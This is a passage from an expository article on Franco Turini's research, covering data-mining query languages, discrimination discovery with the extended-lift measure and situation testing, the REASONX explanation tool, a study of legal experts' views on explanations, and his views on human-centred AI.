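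*KDDML-G* (Turini, 2007) described a version of the system for a grid, a network of computers that share work. This version sent the mining program to the data instead of moving the data to the program, which matters when data can't leave the place that holds them, often for privacy reasons. It could also run parts of an analysis in parallel.

Andrea Romei and Turini later developed XQuake, which added mining to XQuery, the standard query language for XML. *Programming the KDD Process Using XQuery* (Romei and Turini, 2011) demonstrates it on test data that imitate an internet auction site. One query finds rules about which people bid in the same auctions. The next selects completed auctions that satisfy at least ten of those rules, and a third uses those auctions to build a decision tree that predicts an auction's type from its price and quantity. Programmers could turn a mining step into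 a named function and reuse it with a different algorithm or different thresholds. XQuake stored data and mined models in the same format, so the output of any step could be the input of another.

There is little evidence that people outside the group used these systems much. COOP tested Datasift, but only as a prototype. KDDML could run algorithms from Weka, a free collection of mining software, and read from Microsoft's and Oracle's databases. This would have made it easier to adopt, but the number of users is unknown. Some other researchers included KDDML in their overviews of mining languages. *A Survey of the State of the Art in Data Mining* (2016) compared eight languages, including products from Microsoft and Oracle but not KDDML or LDL++.

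## What did he contribute on discrimination and on explaining black-box models?

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), all of the KDD Lab, turned from shopping baskets to records of decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, they warned that a bank could discriminate by using mined rules to decide new cases. If its staff had unfairly refused one group in the past, a mining program would turn that pattern into a rule. But an auditor could use the same methods to uncover the unfair treatment.

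*Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) describes the paper as apparently one of the first on the subject. The CNR's record shows 491 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Students also learn the paper's central measure from *Discrimination Discovery*, lecture slides from MPI-SWS, a Max Planck institute for software research.

### Measuring unequal treatment

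Overall figures can hide discrimination. A bank might treat women fairly on the whole and still refuse most older women who want a car loan. An auditor who didn't already suspect this would have no reason to look for it, so the group used a program to check every combination of attributes that was common enough in the data.

Their measure, extended lift, is the confidence of a rule that includes a protected group, divided by the confidence of the same rule without the group:

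extended lift = confidence(group, context → decision) / confidence(context → decision)

*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), a longer version of the work, gives an invented example in which 25% of people in New York City get a bad credit rating, but 75% of black people there do. The extended lift is the ratio of the two rates, 75/25 = 3. A lift of 1 would mean that black people got bad ratings at the same rate as everyone in the city. The auditor chooses the lift at which a rule counts as discriminatory, because the measure doesn't determine how large a gap the law allows.

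Ruggieri and colleagues tested the method on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. They treated several groups as protected, including foreign workers, people over 52, and women who were married, separated or divorced ("non-single" women). Three of the rules they found were:

| Context | Protected group | Bad ratings in the context | Bad ratings in the group | Extended lift | Group members with bad ratings |
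|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings unknown | Non-single women | 17.8% | 27% | 1.52 | 13 |
| Wants a loan for a used car | Non-single women over 52 | 16.5% | 100% | 6.06 | 3 |
| One to four years in a job, large savings | People over 52 | 11% | 100% | 9 | 2 |

With a threshold of 3, the first rule passes and the other two count as discriminatory. But the highest lifts are based on very few people. With the minimum support set at 0.3%, or three customers, the program also extracted 20 million rules about protected groups, and among so many, some large gaps will arise by chance.

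A gap can also look small if the auditor measures the wrong outcome. Among customers with no checking account who wanted a used car, 96.3% had good ratings, compared with 84.6% of the non-single women among them. The lift for a good rating is 0.88, which looks harmless, but the figures for a bad rating are 3.7% and 15.4%, a lift of 4.15. The 2010 paper therefore includes a stricter test that covers both outcomes.

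### Why deleting an attribute isn't enough

The 2008 paper showed that a bank can still discriminate by race after deleting race from its records, because other attributes can stand in for it. The best-known case is redlining, in which a lender refuses people from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom belong to an ethnic minority.

In the New York example, an auditor can detect this without any record of race. Suppose 95% of people in one neighbourhood get a bad rating, and census data show that 80% of its residents are black. Assume the same share holds among the bank's customers there. Of every 100 customers, 80 are black and only 5 have a good rating. Even if all 5 are black, 75 of the 80 black customers have a bad rating, or 93.75%. The rate for the whole city is 25%, so the extended lift for black people in that neighbourhood is at least 3.75.

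To draw a conclusion about a whole group, and not just its members in one neighbourhood, the auditor needs a second number: the share of the group that the stand-in attribute covers. Ruggieri and colleagues proved a general formula for this case. Let D be the stand-in attribute, A the protected group and B the context. If a share γ of people with D get the bad decision, at least a share β₂ of people with D belong to A, and at least a share β₁ of A have D, then

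confidence(A, B → bad decision) ≥ (β₁/β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1).

They tried the formula on the German data by pretending that the protected attributes were missing. In one narrow group of customers, only 2.7% had bad ratings, but 16.7% of those aged about 30 or under did. Of these younger customers, 95% were non-single women, and 70% of the non-single women in the group were in this age range. The formula shows that at least 8.6% of the non-single women had bad ratings, a lift of at least 3.19. The true lift, calculated from the full data, was 3.37.

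Such results depend on detailed outside knowledge. With very detailed background information, the program inferred 390 rules with a lift of at least 4 under the stricter test. When the researchers limited each background rule to three conditions, its best result was two rules with a lift of 2.45. Real auditors often have only census tables and surveys, so they are closer to the second situation.

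### When is a gap discrimination?

The main objection is that a gap in rates need not be discrimination. Older applicants might have lower incomes or ask for larger loans, and a bank can have lawful reasons to consider both. Ruggieri and colleagues accepted that a rule about a protected group is not in itself evidence of discriminatory actions. A related 2010 paper by Ruggieri, quoted in *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases*, refers to "prima facie" findings. In law, prima facie evidence is enough to require an answer but doesn't settle the case.

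Part of the group's reply is that a rule's context limits the comparison to people who share some relevant circumstances. In *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) added tests of whether a gap is statistically significant, since a rule based on two or three customers may reflect chance. They also proposed correcting the confidence of discriminatory rules before a program uses them.

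In 2011 Turini and two co-authors went further by comparing individuals. They adapted situation testing, in which investigators send out pairs of applicants who differ only in a trait such as ethnicity and see whether an employer or landlord treats them differently. Past records contain no such pairs, so the program looks for similar people instead. For a woman whom a bank refused, it finds the most similar women and the most similar men in the data. If the bank refused seven of the ten most similar women but only two of the ten most similar men, the difference is 50 percentage points. When the difference is large enough, the program labels her as discriminated against.

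A second program can learn from the labels which kinds of people the bank discriminated against. The bank can also change the labelled decisions before it trains a new model, so that the model doesn't learn from the original ones.

Matching similar people answers much of the objection, since income can't explain a gap between people with similar incomes. The gap may still have a lawful reason that the records omit. Matching can also hide discrimination if the program matches people on a stand-in for the protected attribute, such as their neighbourhood.

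In a 2013 case study, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini studied gender and research funding. They used data mining to find groups of proposals in which women might have fared worse than men, then tested those groups with statistical regression. Mining can suggest smaller groups to examine, whereas regression alone usually tests one hypothesis about the whole data set.

### From finding bias to explaining decisions

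An auditor can look for discrimination without knowing how a model works, but a person whom the model refuses may want to know why. In 2018 Turini, Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale and three other colleagues published a survey of methods for explaining black-box models. It divided the field into four problems:

- explaining a whole model, usually by building a simpler model that imitates it;
- explaining one decision;
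- inspecting one aspect of a model, such as how its output changes with a person's age;
- designing a model that people can understand from the start.

The survey became a standard reference, although many newer methods have appeared since. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) still cite it in *REASONX* for the distinction between local explanations, which cover one decision, and global ones, which cover a whole model.

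Turini returned to constraint logic programming with REASONX (short for "reason to explain"), which he developed with Ruggieri and Laura State, a researcher at Pisa and the Scuola Normale Superiore. The first account, *Reason to explain* (2023), was for readers from several disciplines, and *Declarative Reasoning on Explanations Using Constraint Logic Programming* (2023) described the technical design. The 2026 paper added a full set of definitions and more tests.

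REASONX is an explanation tool that lets users set their own conditions and leave some details of a case open, whereas most such tools handle one fixed question about one fully described case. It works on decision trees, models that predict through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, such as "income is above 30,000 and age is at most 40", so a constraint solver can reason about it.

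One of the paper's examples is a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid. It adds the room temperature to the extra warmth from a heater and predicts "liquid" if the total is between 0 and 100 degrees. In a room at −10 with 20 degrees from the heater, the total is 10 and the water is liquid. Suppose a user asks what heater setting would change the prediction in the same room. In simplified notation, the query is:

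```
project(
  sat(cross(
    inst(actual, liquid),
    inst(changed, not_liquid),
    {actual.room = -10, actual.heater = 20,
     changed.room = actual.room})),
  changed)
```

The system evaluates it from the inside out:

1. **inst** collects the routes through the tree that lead to each prediction. The actual cup has one route, with a total between 0 and 100. The changed cup has two, with a total of 0 or less, or of 100 or more.
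2. **cross** joins these routes with the user's conditions, which gives two combinations.
3. **sat** removes any combination that can't be true. Here both can.
4. **project** keeps only the conditions on the changed cup. The heater must add 10 degrees or less, or 110 or more.

Another operation, **inf**, finds the smallest change for each combination, which here means turning the heater down to 10 or up to 110. If the user adds that the heater can't go above 50, **sat** removes the second option. In a loan case, similar conditions could stop the system from suggesting that an applicant become younger or change their place of birth.

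The user can also leave the heater setting open and ask about every cup in a room at −10. REASONX then returns the condition for the water to be liquid, which is that the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees. Such open questions are a problem for **inf**, because a liquid cup can be arbitrarily close to the freezing point without reaching it, so no closest case exists. An operation called **relax** solves this by moving such limits by a tiny amount.

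The design resembles the group's earlier work on combining logic programs. Every operation takes sets of conditions and returns another set, so users can use one query's answer in the next. The queries run on a metainterpreter whose rules closely follow the operations' definitions. State and colleagues argue that this makes the program easier to check than ordinary code, and cite 1993 work by Antonio Brogi and others on such metaprogramming.

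To explain a black-box model, REASONX needs a decision tree that imitates it. State and colleagues tried this with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was right 85.1% of the time, and a small tree that imitated it made the same prediction in 92.1% of cases. In the other 7.9%, an explanation based on the tree gives reasons for a prediction that the model didn't make. To estimate how far each suggested change can be trusted, REASONX therefore tests up to 10,000 examples, a limit the user can change, on the original model. These examples may include unrealistic combinations, because the sampling ignores links between attributes such as age and education.

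The tool can also compare models. State and colleagues trained two trees on different halves of the census data, to imitate a model before and after an update. For one man, a capital gain just above 5,095.5 would have changed the first tree's prediction to "over $50,000", but the second required more than 5,119. If a bank's model changed in the same way, a customer could follow advice based on the old model and still be refused under the new one.

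REASONX still has practical limits. It handles only conditions that it can write as linear equations or inequalities, and it starts each new query from scratch. When it looks for the smallest change, it may miss equally good answers that involve categories, such as a different type of job. Its direct users are developers, who write their questions in Python.

### What legal experts wanted

Bank customers and their lawyers need explanations they can easily use. In *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo et al., 2025), Turini and five co-authors asked legal experts to judge explanations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but it mentions a right to an explanation only in its preamble, so lawyers disagree about whether that right is binding.

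The team contacted about thirty academics and practitioners who worked on law and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the team held six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts imagined being legal advisers to a bank whose model had refused a customer credit. The model had correctly identified a high-risk customer in one case and made a mistake in the other.

Every expert saw a chart of which attributes mattered most to the model overall. Each also saw two of three local explanations: a chart for the individual customer, examples of changes that would have led to approval, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different result. The rules came from LORE, a method Turini helped develop.

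The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The overall chart did worst, because it gave customers no information about their own case. Opinions on LORE ranged from "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible", but only four people judged it. The experts gave similar answers whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer.

They wanted plain text alongside charts, and details of the customer's own case supplemented by general information about the model. One suggested a short explanation with further layers for people who wanted more. Experts in two interviews also wanted a justification, meaning the reasons the decision was lawful, which most explanation methods don't provide. For example, a customer who learns that a smaller loan would have been approved can apply again, but still doesn't know whether the refusal was discriminatory.

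Nine people can't represent the legal profession, and State and colleagues presented the results as a limited illustration. The study also left out the EU's later AI Act, which includes its own right to an explanation for some decisions. REASONX meets some of the experts' wishes by letting users add background knowledge and ask follow-up questions, but its answers are still lists of conditions and not plain text.

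According to the 2026 REASONX paper, few explanation methods let users interact with them, and most describe a decision without letting users reason about it. Researchers are using large language models to turn explanations into readable text, and using logic to give some explanations formal guarantees.

### His own views

Turini gave his views on AI in a short interview for the European project Humane-AI, published as KDD Lab's *Franco Turini interview @ Workshops to design a Human Centered AI roadmap*. The page has no date, but the workshops took place in Paris in 2019, and Dino Pedreschi also spoke there (Pedreschi 2019, *Interview with Dino Pedreschi*).

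Turini's main point was that people should be able to understand the AI they use. He was also concerned that companies such as Google collect the data that train AI systems. He said people should own the basic data, then rephrased this as having access to them. He said personalised advertising could be pleasant, but when it came to voting, "I don't think it is much fair for humans."

When asked to suggest an ambitious European project, he proposed "democratizing" AI tools by making them understandable and usable. He wanted computer scientists to work on this with philosophers, ethicists and politicians, though he wasn't sure politicians understood what was going on.
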